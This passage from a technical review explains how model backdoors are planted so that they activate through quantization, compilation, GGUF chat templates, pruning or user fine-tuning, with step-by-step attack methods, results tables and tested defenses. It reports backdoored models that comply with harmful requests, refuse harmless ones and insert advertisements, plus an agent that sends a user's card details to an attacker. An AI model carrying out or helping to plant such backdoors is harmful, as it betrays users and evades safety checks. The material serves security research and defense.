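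Suppose an ordinary image gives a neuron the inputs 1, 1, 1 and 2, and adding the trigger changes them to 1, 3, 0 and 2. The neuron's output is then:

| Rounding | Stored integers | Ordinary image | Image with trigger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 0.97 | 1.71 |
| To the nearest value | 7, 3, −1, 0 | 0.90 | 1.60 |
| Tampered | 7, 4, −2, 0 | 0.90 | 1.90 |

On the ordinary image, the effects of the two altered weights cancel out, so the output is the same as with normal rounding. On the image with the trigger, they raise the output by 0.30. A shift in one neuron would rarely change the model's answer, but the tampered quantizer rounds the weights in every layer so that the shifts add up.

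The malicious code works with the user's model and a small set of unlabeled calibration images. It first designs a patch that pushes the original model toward the attacker's class, which leaves less for the rounding to do. It then adds the patch to copies of the calibration images and estimates, for each weight, which direction of rounding helps the backdoor and which preserves accuracy on ordinary images:

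- Where the two directions agree, the code rounds the weight that way.
- Where they conflict, the code favors the backdoor for only a small share of the weights, namely those that help it most for the least loss of accuracy.
- It rounds the remaining weights so that each layer's output on ordinary images stays close to the original, as an honest optimization-based quantizer would.

This balance keeps the model accurate. When Chen and colleagues ignored accuracy in choosing which weights to favor, the attack on a ResNet18 succeeded 93% of the time, but the model's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 31%. With the full method, the attack succeeded 88% of the time and accuracy was 91%.

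The attacker has to control the rounding code but does not need to see the model or the calibration data, because the user runs the code. Chen and colleagues suggest that an attacker could add the code to an open-source library, publish a package named to resemble a well-known one, or work for a company that quantizes models for customers. They also write that earlier quantization attacks required control of both training and quantization. This overstates the difference, since the attacks by Ma and colleagues and by Egashira and colleagues work when the user runs unmodified tools.

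The table compares normal and tampered quantization on some of the tested models. ViT is an image classifier built on the transformer, the design behind language models. BERT is an early language model, used here to classify text.

| Model and task | Accuracy at 4 bits, honest | Accuracy at 4 bits, tampered | ASR at 4 bits | Accuracy at 8 bits, honest | Accuracy at 8 bits, tampered | ASR at 8 bits |
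| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 91.6% | 91.4% | 87.8% | 92.1% | 88.9% | 35.1% |
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | 53.0% | 53.4% | 78.5% | 53.4% | 20.5% | 95.3% |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 90.3% | 89.7% | 99.9% | 91.1% | 90.5% | 61.3% |
| ViT, CIFAR-10 | 96.4% | 97.3% | 100% | 97.5% | 97.2% | 99.2% |
| BERT, short film reviews | 85.3% | 84.9% | 100% | 85.9% | 85.1% | 99.2% |
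| BERT, long film reviews | 90.8% | 90.8% | 85.2% | 90.3% | 63.3% | 70.6% |

The attack is less reliable at 8 bits because the quantization steps are about 18 times smaller, so each rounding choice moves a weight less. To compensate, the code has to round many more weights in the backdoor's favor, which sometimes ruins the model's accuracy. ViT remained vulnerable at 8 bits.

The tampered models were sometimes more accurate than those quantized the standard way. A ResNet18 that the chip maker Qualcomm publishes for use on devices had an accuracy at 4 bits of 64.0% after tampering and 56.7% after standard quantization. This is probably because the tampered quantizer also optimizes the rounding of the other weights. A user who chose between two quantizers by accuracy alone might therefore pick the malicious one.

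Neural Cleanse, a detector that searches for unusually small triggers, flagged seven of nine tampered image classifiers. Chen and colleagues then tested two changes to the attack. One made the trigger stop working when slightly altered, and the other planted decoy backdoors for other classes. Either change kept the target class below the detection threshold in all nine classifiers.

### LLMQuA, which extends the idea to language models

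QuRA needs gradients, which show how a small change in each weight would affect the model's answer. Quantizers for large language models often don't compute gradients, and they process one layer at a time. Their calibration text is also a small, general sample that gives an attacker little to build a backdoor from. *LLMQuA* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), presented at the ACM Web Conference, describes an attack that the same team designed for these conditions.

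LLMQuA borrows from knowledge editing, which changes specific associations in a model without retraining it. The attacker supplies a few pairs of tokens, and the tampered quantizer distorts the weights so that the model processes the first token of each pair as if it meant the second. The quantizer also adjusts each layer's quantization parameters to keep the typical range of internal values unchanged. Chen and colleagues describe the attack as low-overhead, presumably because it needs few examples and no gradients.

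They tested two uses of the attack. In the first, it helped harmful text get past a language model acting as a content moderator, and reduced the model's accuracy by up to 67.91% on samples it had previously classified correctly. In the second, it made models refuse over 90% of the harmless requests it targeted. The average loss of general ability was negligible.

Chen and colleagues also tested a range of defenses that users could apply at deployment. Many either failed to detect LLMQuA reliably or required substantially more computation or effort to counter it. Detection may therefore be possible but too expensive for someone who quantized a model to save money.

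### Checking a quantizer's work

Chen and colleagues suggest checking for QuRA by comparing the quantized weights with the originals. In the four-weight block, the tampered version changes 0.31 by 0.09 and −0.12 by 0.08, both more than half a step. Even one such change would be suspicious if the user had asked for simple rounding. With GPTQ and other optimization-based methods, an untampered conversion can also change weights by more than half a step, so the user would need to know what errors are normal.

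A more general check is to repeat the conversion with a trusted tool and compare the files. A difference proves tampering only if every untampered conversion gives exactly the same file. llama.cpp's k-quants do not guarantee this by default, but Liu and Tsai confirmed that one compiler setting removed the differences in output between the two platforms they tested, with no measurable loss of quality.

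Without that setting, a checker has to tolerate small differences, and an attacker can hide changes among them. Liu and Tsai estimate that scattered changes to as many as 0.2% of the weights could go unnoticed. A targeted edit to the embedding, the part of the model that turns tokens into numbers, also passed their statistical test. They therefore recommend accepting only exact matches.

Even an exact match does not rule out a harmful importance matrix. A volunteer could deliberately choose one and then quantize the model correctly, and anyone who repeated the conversion with the same matrix would get the same file.

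### ImpNet, a backdoor that a compiler inserts

In 1984 the computer scientist Ken Thompson showed that a trusted compiler, the program that turns source code into machine code, could insert a backdoor into a program whose source code is clean. *ImpNet* (Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) applied this argument to neural networks, which also go through a compiler when they are prepared for a particular processor.

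They modified TVM, a popular compiler for machine learning, so that it added a small trigger detector to the compiled model. The program runs the model as usual, but if the detector finds the trigger, the program replaces the model's answer with the attacker's. The weights do not change. An attacker could distribute a model compiled this way, distribute the compiler itself, or contribute the malicious code to an open-source compiler. (Attackers can also exploit an untampered compiler by preparing the model instead.)

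Because the detector is ordinary code, it can look for patterns that almost never occur by accident. In images, it looks for a 10-by-10-pixel patch in which a fixed pattern determines whether each of the 300 color values equals a reference value or differs slightly from it. The patch is invisible to the eye. In text, it measures the gaps between repeated uses of a word such as "and". Clifford and colleagues searched Wikipedia for their pattern of gaps and found no match.

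The attack succeeded every time on both images and text and had no effect on ordinary inputs, so testing the deployed model would be unlikely to expose it. The text trigger has only an estimated 4.8 million possible patterns, so a determined tester who knew the scheme might try them all, but nobody could find the image patch by guessing.

Backdoor detectors that examine weights or training data also fail, because ImpNet changes neither. An expert could inspect the compiled program, but this takes a lot of work. In a compiled BERT, ImpNet's trigger-detection code added about 600 lines to a function of 12,000 lines. Some function names gave clues to its purpose, but an attacker distributing the compiled model could remove them. A defender could also run each input twice, once with a little random noise, and check whether the answers differ completely. This doubles the computation, and an attacker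 could design a trigger that survives noise.

Clifford and colleagues concluded that the only real solution is provenance, meaning verifiable evidence of how each step produced the final program. Until that exists, they urge anyone using models for safety-critical purposes to reject precompiled models and any proprietary compiler they cannot verify.

### Poisoned chat templates in GGUF files

The chat template in a GGUF file is a short program that formats each conversation for the model. It runs on every request and can add text of its own, either every time or only under certain conditions. In *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level* (July 2025), Fogel reported for the company Pillar Security that an attacker could download a GGUF file, edit its template and upload the altered file. In a demonstration with Microsoft's Phi-4-mini, the edited template caused the model to add a malicious script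 only when the user asked for HTML.

This attack leaves the weights unchanged and does not depend on rounding. It is still a risk of conversion, because whoever makes the GGUF file also chooses its template.

Fogel, Cohen and colleagues at Pillar and Fujitsu later measured the effect in 18 models (*Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, 2026). Their templates added a hidden instruction whenever the user's message contained a certain phrase. When the instruction was to give plausible but wrong answers, average accuracy on factual questions fell from 90% to 15%. Models instructed to include the attacker's web address did so 90% of the time. Without the phrase, the poisoned template produces exactly the same text as the clean one. Results were similar in all four inference engines tested, including llama.cpp and Ollama.

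They also attacked agents. In a simulated online shop, a web-browsing agent sent the user's name, address and card details to the attacker as soon as the checkout form appeared, then completed the purchase normally. This happened in all four runs that reached checkout. On the AgentDojo benchmark, the attack succeeded 61% of the time with Mistral-8B and 69% with GPT-OSS-20B, but only 19% with Qwen3-8B, which often focused on the user's task or ran out of tokens while reasoning. AgentDojo's defense against malicious instructions made no measurable difference, because it marks untrusted text from outside sources, while the template puts its instruction in the system prompt.

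Pillar told Hugging Face about the problem on June 6, 2025. It also reported that the site showed only the template from the first GGUF file in a repository, so an attacker could put a clean template in that file and a poisoned one in the popular Q4_K_M file. Hugging Face replied on June 13 that this was a matter of how the site displays templates, not a vulnerability. It planned no immediate changes but would consider the issue in future versions. The developers of LM Studio, a program for running models locally, replied on June 20 that users are responsible for reviewing and downloading trusted models.

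In the 2026 study, poisoned files passed all of Hugging Face's automated security scans, and Fogel and colleagues called templates a "currently undefended attack surface". An earlier flaw in the llama-cpp-python library let a template run arbitrary code on the user's computer. Developers can fix that kind of flaw by restricting what templates may do, but a poisoned template only adds text, which every template must be able to do.

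Rebuilding the weights would not expose this attack either. Liu and Tsai reused the published file's template in their trial conversions, so they would have copied a poisoned one. Users can compare the template in the file they downloaded with the original developer's. The malicious addition may be fewer than ten lines among hundreds, but it is readable text, unlike a change in the weights. A platform could check templates for all its users because there are few distinct ones. Fogel and colleagues counted only 3,130 among the more than 1.8 million GGUF files that Hugging Face hosted in April 2026.

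## Backdoors activated by pruning

Pruning gives an attacker a simpler way to hide a backdoor than quantization does. Quantization changes almost every weight slightly, while pruning deletes some weights and, in the simplest methods, leaves the others unchanged. An attacker who can predict which weights will be deleted can use them to mask harmful behavior stored in the rest until the model is pruned. Tian and colleagues showed in 2021 that pruning can activate a backdoor in image classifiers, and Egashira and colleagues showed the same for language models in 2025.

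### Image classifiers that misbehave once pruned

In *Stealthy Backdoors as Compression Artifacts*, Tian and colleagues trained both behaviors jointly, much as Hong and colleagues did for quantization. At every training step, their program compressed the current model and computed one loss over both versions:

(1 − β) · CE(*f*(*x*), *y*) + β · CE(*f*(*x*ₜ), *y*) + α · [ (1 − γ) · CE(*C*(*x*), *y*) + γ · CE(*C*(*x*ₜ), *y*ₜ) ]

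*C* is the compressed version of the full-precision model *f*, the constants α, β and γ weight the terms, and *x*ₜ and *y*ₜ are again the triggered image and the attacker's class. The loss has the same aims as Hong and colleagues' loss, but its third term also keeps the compressed model accurate on ordinary images. Tian and colleagues also trained the released model to imitate a clean model's outputs instead of just the correct labels, to make it look more like a clean model.

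Tian and colleagues used structured pruning, which removes whole filters, the groups of weights that each respond to one visual pattern. An automatic tool decided what share of the filters to remove from each layer. Its choice depended on the model, so the attacker had to predict it. They ran the tool on a clean model, trained the backdoor to activate when those shares were removed, and then checked whether the tool chose similar shares for the backdoored model. The first guess was usually close enough. In one case, with ResNet18, they had to repeat the cycle, which raised the average attack success rate (ASR) from 73% to 98%.

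The trigger was a white square. The table gives the average ASR over five runs, each with a different target class:

| Network and images | After pruning 30% | After 8-bit quantization |
| --- | --- | --- |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 89.5% | 99.7% |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 96.8% | 80.0% |
| MobileNet, CIFAR-10 | 91.0% | 99.8% |
| VGG16, traffic signs | 92.8% | 88.1% |
| ResNet18, traffic signs | 99.4% | 99.9% |
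| MobileNet, traffic signs | 99.2% | 73.9% |

Before compression, all the models classified images with the square almost as accurately as ordinary images. The pruning attack was more consistent than the quantization attack, with a standard deviation between runs of at most 9 points, compared with up to 37. Ma and colleagues also found joint training unstable for quantization. Removing filters changes a model much more than 8-bit rounding does, which may make it easier to train two different behaviors. Pruning also reduces accuracy on ordinary images more, by up to 4 points compared with half a point for quantization.

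The quantization attack depended partly on the user's calibration data. When Tian and colleagues calibrated the traffic-sign VGG16 with photographs of house numbers, the attack's average success rate fell from 88% to 57%.

An attacker often won't know how much the user will prune. Tian and colleagues therefore trained some models against three pruned versions at once, with 30%, 50% and a random level of pruning in between. The ASR stayed above 89% throughout this range, except for the traffic-sign VGG16, where it was 65% at 30% pruning. Many models trained only for 30% pruning quickly lost their backdoor at other levels. All these tests assumed that the user would not retrain the model while pruning it, although many pruning tools normally do so.

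Tian and colleagues also ran two detectors, Neural Cleanse and MNTD, on the models before and after compression. MNTD is a classifier trained on thousands of clean and backdoored models. They measured how often a detector ranks a backdoored model as more suspicious than a clean one, so 50% is no better than guessing. For a CIFAR-10 ResNet18 with a known pruning level, MNTD's score rose from 52% before pruning to 100% after it, and Neural Cleanse's rose from 42% to 100%. Neural Cleanse still failed on the VGG16 trained for a range of pruning levels, scoring 32% before pruning and 18% after. Each figure comes from only 5 backdoored and 10 clean models, but detection clearly improved overall after compression.

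### RIBAC, where the pruning service is dishonest

*RIBAC* (Phan, Shi and colleagues, 2022) considers a different setting, in which the published model is clean and a dishonest compression service adds the backdoor while pruning the model, much as the tampered quantizers in the previous section do. The service's program first learns which weights to delete and what trigger to use, then retrains the remaining weights. On CIFAR-10, the ASR was 100% even when only one weight in 32 remained. At that level of pruning, accuracy on ordinary images was 91.8%, compared with 91.5% for standard magnitude pruning.

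The retraining mainly improved accuracy. Phan and colleagues achieved a very high attack success rate just by choosing the trigger and the weights to delete, without changing the surviving weights. Their pruned models also passed Neural Cleanse, which looks for small patches, whereas this trigger was a faint pattern over the whole image.

### Joint training on a language model

Evans and Tanner applied joint training to Phi-2, the small language model they had also used for low-rank compression. As in that experiment, the backdoor needed a trigger in the input. Pruning 20% of the weights raised the attack success rate from 32.0% to 99.3%. The 32.0% rate before pruning means the backdoor was poorly hidden. Pruning also cut accuracy on ordinary questions from 90.0% to 64.5%, compared with a drop from 91.0% to 88.5% for a version with an ordinary backdoor. Evans and Tanner write that earlier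 examples of pruning-activated backdoors were limited to image classification, but Egashira and colleagues had posted a more effective attack on language models three months earlier.

### How pruning methods score weights

That attack, from *Fewer Weights, More Problems*, targets the three unstructured pruning methods that vLLM supports. Each gives every weight a score and deletes the weights with the lowest scores:

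- **Magnitude pruning:** |*w*|
- **Wanda:** |*w*| · ‖*x*‖
- **SparseGPT:** *w*² / [(*X*ᵀ*X* + λ*I*)⁻¹]ⱼⱼ

Here *w* is the weight and ‖*x*‖ is the size of the input it multiplies, computed as the square root of the sum of that input's squared values over the calibration data. *X* is a matrix of the layer's inputs, with a row for each token and a column for each input. The subscript picks out the entry for the weight's own input, *j*, and λ is a small constant that keeps the matrix inversion stable.

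*A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2023), which introduced Wanda, showed that the SparseGPT score is closely related to the Wanda score. The diagonal entries of *X*ᵀ*X* are the squared input sizes, ‖*x*‖². The other entries are zero if the products of different inputs cancel out over the calibration data. In that case, and with λ set to zero, inverting the matrix turns each ‖*x*‖² into 1/‖*x*‖². Dividing *w*² by this gives *w*² · ‖*x*‖², which is the square of the Wanda score. Squaring does not change the order of positive numbers, so the two scores rank the weights in the same order. If all the inputs are also the same size, Wanda ranks the weights by magnitude alone.

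Real inputs do not meet these conditions exactly, but the methods still agree on most weights. Zhan and colleagues found that a weight's magnitude correlates strongly with both its Wanda and SparseGPT scores. Their attack covers several transformations at once, including the removal of whole layers.

Magnitude pruning and Wanda can delete different weights from the running four-weight block of 0.70, 0.31, −0.12 and 0.04. With inputs of 1, 1, 1 and 2, the Wanda scores are 0.70, 0.31, 0.12 and 0.08, so both methods rank the weights in the same order. If the last input were 4, the weight 0.04 would score 0.16, and Wanda would delete −0.12 first. Such cases matter in large language models, where a few inputs can be about 100 times larger than the rest. When Sun and colleagues pruned half the weights of LLaMA-7B, its average accuracy on seven tasks fell from 60.0% to 46.9% with magnitude pruning,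 but only to 54.2% with Wanda and 54.9% with SparseGPT.

SparseGPT also adjusts the weights that it keeps. Deleting 0.04 from the block lowers the neuron's output by 0.08. If the third input is always 1, SparseGPT can make up the difference by raising the third weight from −0.12 to −0.04. *SparseGPT* (Frantar and Alistarh, 2023) removed 50% to 60% of the weights from models with about 175 billion weights, with little loss of accuracy and no retraining. Wanda and magnitude pruning don't change the surviving weights. Wanda uses calibration data only to choose which weights to delete, and magnitude pruning uses no data.

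### Hiding harm behind weights that will disappear

The attacker in Egashira and colleagues' threat model does not know which of the three methods the user will choose. Because the scores agree so well, the attacker can use Wanda's to prepare for all three:

1. The attacker estimates which weights a user will prune by computing Wanda scores for the original model on general text.
2. In the injection, the attacker trains the harmful behavior into the half of the weights with the highest scores and freezes the rest.
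3. In the repair, the attacker trains the model to behave well again, but changes only the 1% or 5% of the weights with the lowest scores.

In both training phases, the attacker also keeps the model's answers to ordinary requests close to the original's.

Suppose a neuron has eleven inputs, all equal to 1. The injection sets one weight to 0.5, which pushes the model toward a harmful answer. The repair then sets the other ten weights to −0.05 each. These add up to −0.5, so the neuron outputs 0 and the model behaves well. Pruning the ten small weights raises the output to 0.5, and the harmful behavior returns. In a real layer, the weights set by the repair are a small minority, so even light pruning can remove nearly all of them.

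A single weight of −0.5 would also cancel the harmful weight, but a pruner would rank both equally high and probably keep them. The repair therefore has to use many small weights. Unlike the range-based quantization attacks, the repair sets no exact limit on how far each weight may move, as long as the weight's score stays low enough for the user's pruner to delete it.

This depends on the attacker's estimate, which could be wrong because the repair raises the scores of the weights it changes, the user's calibration data may differ from the attacker's, and SparseGPT adjusts weights as it works. Using only the very lowest-scoring weights leaves a margin for these errors. When Egashira and colleagues computed scores on one text collection and pruned with another, the pruner deleted more than 99% of the hiding weights in most cases. The share was about 95% to 97% for OLMo-2-7B when they pruned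 20% of its weights. It was lowest, at 91% to 94%, for SparseGPT with 2:4 pruning, which zeroes two of every four consecutive weights so that some chips can run the model faster.

The number of weights needed to hide the backdoor before pruning depends on the behavior being hidden. For a chat model that complies with harmful requests after pruning, 1% of the weights was generally enough, and using 10% noticeably weakened the attack. For one that refuses harmless requests, at least 5% was needed. Egashira and colleagues suggest that a chat model easily relearns to refuse dangerous requests because its original training already taught it to, while relearning to give useful answers takes more weights.

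### Where the language-model attack works and where it fails

The main experiments used five chat models with 7 to 9 billion weights. Egashira and colleagues measured the loss of safety training with 300 harmful requests and a judge model, as in their GGUF experiments. The table gives the share of harmful answers:

| Attacked model | Unpruned | Magnitude, 20% | Wanda, 20% | Wanda, 50% | SparseGPT, 20% | SparseGPT, 50% |
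| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.3% | 95.7% | 93.0% | 93.0% | 78.7% | 86.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.0% | 92.3% | 93.3% | 92.3% | 22.0% | 36.0% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 3.0% | 94.3% | 91.7% | 80.7% | 92.7% | 89.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.0% | 89.3% | 87.3% | 91.0% | 64.7% | 80.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 6.7% | 93.7% | 96.3% | 91.7% | 59.7% | 78.3% |

For the attacked Qwen2.5-7B, the rate rose from 9.3% before pruning to 95.7% after magnitude pruning removed 20% of the weights, and to 86.7% after SparseGPT removed half. The original Qwen model had rates of 7.7%, 8.0% and 17.3% in the same conditions, so pruning alone explains little of the increase. Before pruning, the attacked Llama and Mistral models looked safer than the originals, with rates of 2.0% compared with 7.3% for Llama and 6.7% compared with 43.7% for Mistral.

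Tests of general ability would not have exposed the attack. After Wanda removed 20% of the weights, the attacked Qwen model averaged 69.5% on five standard tests, compared with 70.4% for a clean Qwen model pruned the same way. Egashira and colleagues left out magnitude pruning at 50% because it ruins even clean models. The original Qwen scored zero on coding and mathematics after being pruned that way.

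SparseGPT was usually the hardest method to exploit. On Llama-3.1-8B at 20% sparsity, the attack reached only 22.0% with SparseGPT, compared with 93.3% with Wanda. The attacker's estimate was equally accurate for both methods, which each deleted 99.7% of the hiding weights. SparseGPT was probably harder to exploit because it then adjusted the surviving weights. In the eleven-input neuron, deleting the ten small weights would raise the output from 0 to 0.5, and SparseGPT could bring it back to 0 by lowering the remaining weight from 0.5 to 0. On a real model, SparseGPT can correct only the output changes that occur on the calibration text, and general text contains few harmful requests.

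The attack on Llama had practically no effect with SparseGPT and 2:4 pruning. The attacked model gave harmful answers to 19.3% of requests, compared with 18.7% for the original. However, this pruning also cut the original's average test score from 67.3% to 27.2%, so few people would want to use the pruned model.

The other two behaviors followed a similar pattern. After pruning, attacked models refused up to 98.7% of harmless requests and mentioned McDonald's in up to 99.5% of answers. However, the advertising attack was especially weak with SparseGPT. Llama mentioned the brand in 98.8% of answers after Wanda removed 50% of the weights, but in only 9.1% after SparseGPT removed 20%. Mistral mentioned it in 1.7% of answers after SparseGPT removed 20%. Light pruning sometimes weakened the attack with Wanda too. OLMo mentioned the brand in 96.6% of answers after Wanda removed 50% of the weights,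 but in 27.3% after it removed 20%.

Larger models were also vulnerable. Egashira and colleagues attacked versions of Qwen2.5 with 14 and 32 billion weights, using the same method without further tuning. After Wanda removed half the weights, the two models gave harmful answers to 93.3% and 90.7% of requests. With SparseGPT, the figures were 85.0% and 41.0%.

Quantizing the pruned model did not remove the harmful behavior. After 2:4 pruning with Wanda, 4-bit GPTQ quantization lowered Qwen2.5-7B's rate of harmful answers from 76.7% to 69.3%. After pruning with SparseGPT, it raised the rate from 50.7% to 64.7%. Pruning has already removed the weights that hid the harmful behavior, so the behavior no longer depends on fine details that rounding could destroy.

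### Safety-focused calibration and restored weights

Egashira and colleagues tested whether users could prevent the loss of safety training by calibrating the pruner with harmful requests and refusals instead of general text. They also tried putting the lowest-scoring 5% of the weights back after pruning, so that the user prunes 45% instead of 50%. The table shows the rate of harmful answers with each remedy:

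| Model and method, 50% pruning | No remedy | Safety-focused calibration | Weights restored by original model's scores | Weights restored by published model's scores |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SparseGPT | 86.7% | 3.7% | 3.7% | 34.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Wanda | 93.0% | 90.3% | 14.0% | 75.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, SparseGPT | 36.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 3.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Wanda | 92.3% | 93.3% | 1.3% | 35.7% |
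| OLMo-2-7B, SparseGPT | 89.3% | 1.0% | 2.7% | 54.7% |
| OLMo-2-7B, Wanda | 80.7% | 86.7% | 5.0% | 71.0% |

Safety-focused calibration almost eliminated the harmful answers with SparseGPT but did not help with Wanda, as expected from how the two methods use the data. SparseGPT adjusts the remaining weights to keep each layer's output on the calibration text close to what it was before pruning. The unpruned model was good at refusing, so including refusals in that text helps preserve them. Wanda uses the text only to choose which weights to delete, and the hiding weights are so small that it still deletes them.

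The remedy lowered the average test score by 3 to 4 points with SparseGPT. The experiment favored the defender, because the calibration examples came from the same dataset that the attacker had trained on. A user also has to guess the kind of harm in advance, since refusals of dangerous requests would not obviously help against a model that inserts advertisements.

Replacing the calibration data with data not chosen for safety gave less protection. With Open Platypus, a collection of reasoning tasks, the rate for Qwen with SparseGPT at 50% fell from 86.7% to 55.0%, but with Wanda it barely changed. A collection of school mathematics problems made little difference with either method.

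Restoring weights works well if the user knows which ones the attacker used for the repair, as the column for the original model's scores shows. In practice, the user has only the published model, where the repair has raised the scores of the hiding weights, so the lowest 5% are no longer the same ones. Restoring weights by the published model's scores still helped, but left rates of 34% or more in five of the six cases. If the attacker started from a public model that the user can identify, the user could compute the scores on that model instead. Egashira and colleagues did not test this, and a user who has a trusted original could prune that model instead of the published one.

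### Fine-tuning after pruning

Users can also fine-tune the model after pruning while keeping the deleted weights at zero, an option that vLLM supports. Egashira and colleagues tried this on the attacked Qwen2.5-7B after 2:4 pruning. Fine-tuning on general instructions improved its test scores but did not make it safer. When half the examples were harmful requests paired with refusals, the rate of harmful answers dropped almost to zero after five training steps, and the test scores improved about as much as before.

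This remedy takes little extra work and does not depend on which pruning method the user chose, but the safety examples again came from the dataset that the attacker had used. The user also has to know what is wrong with the model. Someone who tests it with harmful requests after pruning would find out quickly, since the attacked Qwen then answered most of them, but a user who checks only general ability would have no reason to add the safety examples.

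## Harmful behavior activated by the user's own fine-tuning

Fine-tuning usually weakens a hidden backdoor. Five passes of it removed most of Q-Misalign, a few steps of safety training repaired the pruned Qwen model, and fine-tuning can also disable some backdoors that depend on particular hardware. But an attacker can also design a backdoor that fine-tuning activates. *Watch Your Steps* (Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues, 2025; first titled "Finetuning-Activated Backdoors in LLMs") demonstrated this in language models with 1 to 3 billion weights. After the user fine-tunes the model on harmless data, it starts inserting advertisements, complying with harmful requests or refusing harmless ones.

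Fine-tuning is harder for the attacker to exploit than quantization. A quantizer follows a known rule, so the attacker can work out in advance that a weight of 0.31 will become 0.30. Fine-tuning might move the same weight to 0.3104 or 0.3097, depending on the user's data, the number and size of the training steps, and whether the user trains all the weights or only an adapter. The attacker knows none of this, so they can't compute safe ranges for the weights or be sure that any particular weight will disappear.

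### Simulating a user who has not arrived yet

The attack, called FAB, uses meta-learning, which trains a model according to how it will behave after further training. In each round, the attacker's program does the following:

1. It copies the current model and briefly fine-tunes the copy on ordinary instructions and answers.
2. It measures how unlikely the fine-tuned copy is to give the harmful answers.
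3. It makes the same measurement on another copy, after adding random noise to the weights.
4. It measures how much the current model's outputs differ from a clean model's.
5. It adjusts the current model to reduce a weighted sum of the three measurements, and discards the copies.

The sum is:

λ₁ · KL(θ, θ₀) + λ₂ · *A*(ft(θ)) + λ₃ · *A*(θ + ε)

Here θ is the weights the attacker will release, θ₀ is the clean model's weights, ft is the simulated fine-tuning and ε is the noise. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two models' predicted probabilities differ. *A* is the cross-entropy of the harmful answers.

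Minimizing the second term exactly takes a lot of computation, because it requires calculating how each starting weight affects the result of the whole simulated run. By the chain rule, the gradient is *J*ᵀ*g*, where *g* is the gradient of *A* at the fine-tuned weights and *J* describes how each final weight depends on each starting weight. For one step of plain gradient descent with step size η, *J* = *I* − η*H*, where *I* is the identity matrix and *H* contains the second derivatives of the fine-tuning loss. Gloaguen and colleagues avoid these second derivatives by replacing *J* with *I*, a standard shortcut that is most accurate when the steps are small.

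Suppose the simulated run moves a weight from 0.31 to 0.33, and the harmful answers would be more likely if it ended at 0.34. With the shortcut, the program raises the starting weight to 0.32, on the assumption that fine-tuning will again add 0.02.

The attacker adds noise because the user's fine-tuning will differ from the simulation. The noise trains the model to show the harmful behavior after many different small changes to its weights. In an advertising attack on Llama-3.2-1B, Gloaguen and colleagues fine-tuned the released model on medical questions and measured how often it mentioned McDonald's afterward. The rate was 11.9% when the attacker had used only the simulation, 0.2% with only the noise and 40.1% with both.

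The attacker must choose the weight of the KL term carefully. In an over-refusal attack on Phi-2, a weight that was too low made the model refuse 96% of harmless requests before any fine-tuning. With a weight that was too high, the model refused 10% before fine-tuning on mathematics and only 23% after. An intermediate weight gave refusal rates of 5% before fine-tuning and 83% after.

### Advertising, harmful requests and over-refusal

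Gloaguen and colleagues fine-tuned the attacked models on four public datasets: Alpaca (general instructions), CodeAlpaca (programming), OpenMathInstruct (mathematics) and PubMedQA (biomedical questions). The table gives the attack success rates. For harmful requests, it also includes the original models, because ordinary fine-tuning weakens safety training too.

| Behavior and model | Before | Alpaca | CodeAlpaca | OpenMathInstruct | PubMedQA |
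| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Advertising, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.3% | 0.1% | 11.3% | 27.5% | 48.3% |
| Advertising, Phi-2 | 0.3% | 0.6% | 47.2% | 65.3% | 43.8% |
| Harmful requests, Llama-3.2-1B | 14.2% | 51.5% | 82.8% | 93.0% | 73.6% |
| Harmful requests, original Llama-3.2-1B | 13.9% | 10.6% | 32.6% | 19.8% | 8.8% |
| Harmful requests, Llama-3.2-3B | 3.1% | 55.5% | 89.9% | 94.7% | 92.1% |
| Harmful requests, original Llama-3.2-3B | 4.4% | 11.0% | 42.7% | 24.2% | 22.5% |
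| Over-refusal, Llama-3.2-1B | 1.8% | 2.0% | 0.7% | 25.2% | not tested |
| Over-refusal, Phi-2 | 4.6% | 6.0% | 8.7% | 21.7% | not tested |

The attack fails when fine-tuning on the user's data trains the model to do the opposite of the planted behavior. Alpaca consists of everyday requests with normal answers, so fine-tuning on it trains the model not to advertise or refuse in the situations the attacker targets. Mathematics problems contain little about how to answer a question about holidays, and the planted behavior survives fine-tuning on them. Alpaca did activate the attack on safety training, presumably because it has few examples of refusing dangerous requests.

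Guessing the user's dataset doesn't help the attacker. Gloaguen and colleagues ran the simulation with each of the four datasets, and each resulting attack worked worst when the user fine-tuned on the dataset used in the simulation. Simulating with Alpaca, a general-purpose dataset, gave the best results on the other three.

A planted behavior can also require an input trigger. In one version, Llama-3.2-1B advertised only after fine-tuning and only when the prompt contained the word "sudo". After fine-tuning, the advertising rate was between 40% and 68% with the word and at most 0.4% without it.

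Gloaguen and colleagues describe the effect on general ability as small, but some of the losses are noticeable. The Llama-3.2-3B backdoored to comply with harmful requests solved 42.7% of the HumanEval programming tasks, compared with 56.7% for the original model. An attacker could compensate by making the model unusually good at something else. Gloaguen and colleagues trained another Llama-3.2-3B in Galician, which most models handle poorly. It scored 48% on a Galician benchmark, compared with 42% for a model without that training, and after fine-tuning on PubMedQA it included advertising in 92% of its answers.

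### User choices that weaken the attack

Gloaguen and colleagues varied the user's training method in the advertising attack on Llama-3.2-1B and repeated each test five times. The average success rates were:

| User's choice | PubMedQA | CodeAlpaca | OpenMathInstruct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Default (all weights, 2,000 steps) | 43.6% | 12.7% | 26.1% |
| 10,000 steps | 31.1% | 10.9% | 8.2% |
| LoRA adapter | 8.8% | 0.2% | 3.6% |
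| Steps twice as large | 0.6% | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| Steps a fifth as large | 4.8% | 0.3% | 4.0% |
| Step size raised gradually at the start | 18.8% | 1.0% | 13.7% |
| Adafactor optimizer instead of AdamW | 2.5% | 5.4% | 0.9% |

The paper calls the attack strongly robust to these fine-tuning choices, including LoRA and the step size. The figures support that for longer training, but not for most of the other changes. LoRA matters most in practice, because many people fine-tune with it to save memory. The paper's better argument is that the attack succeeds if a popular model turns harmful for even a small share of the people who fine-tune it.

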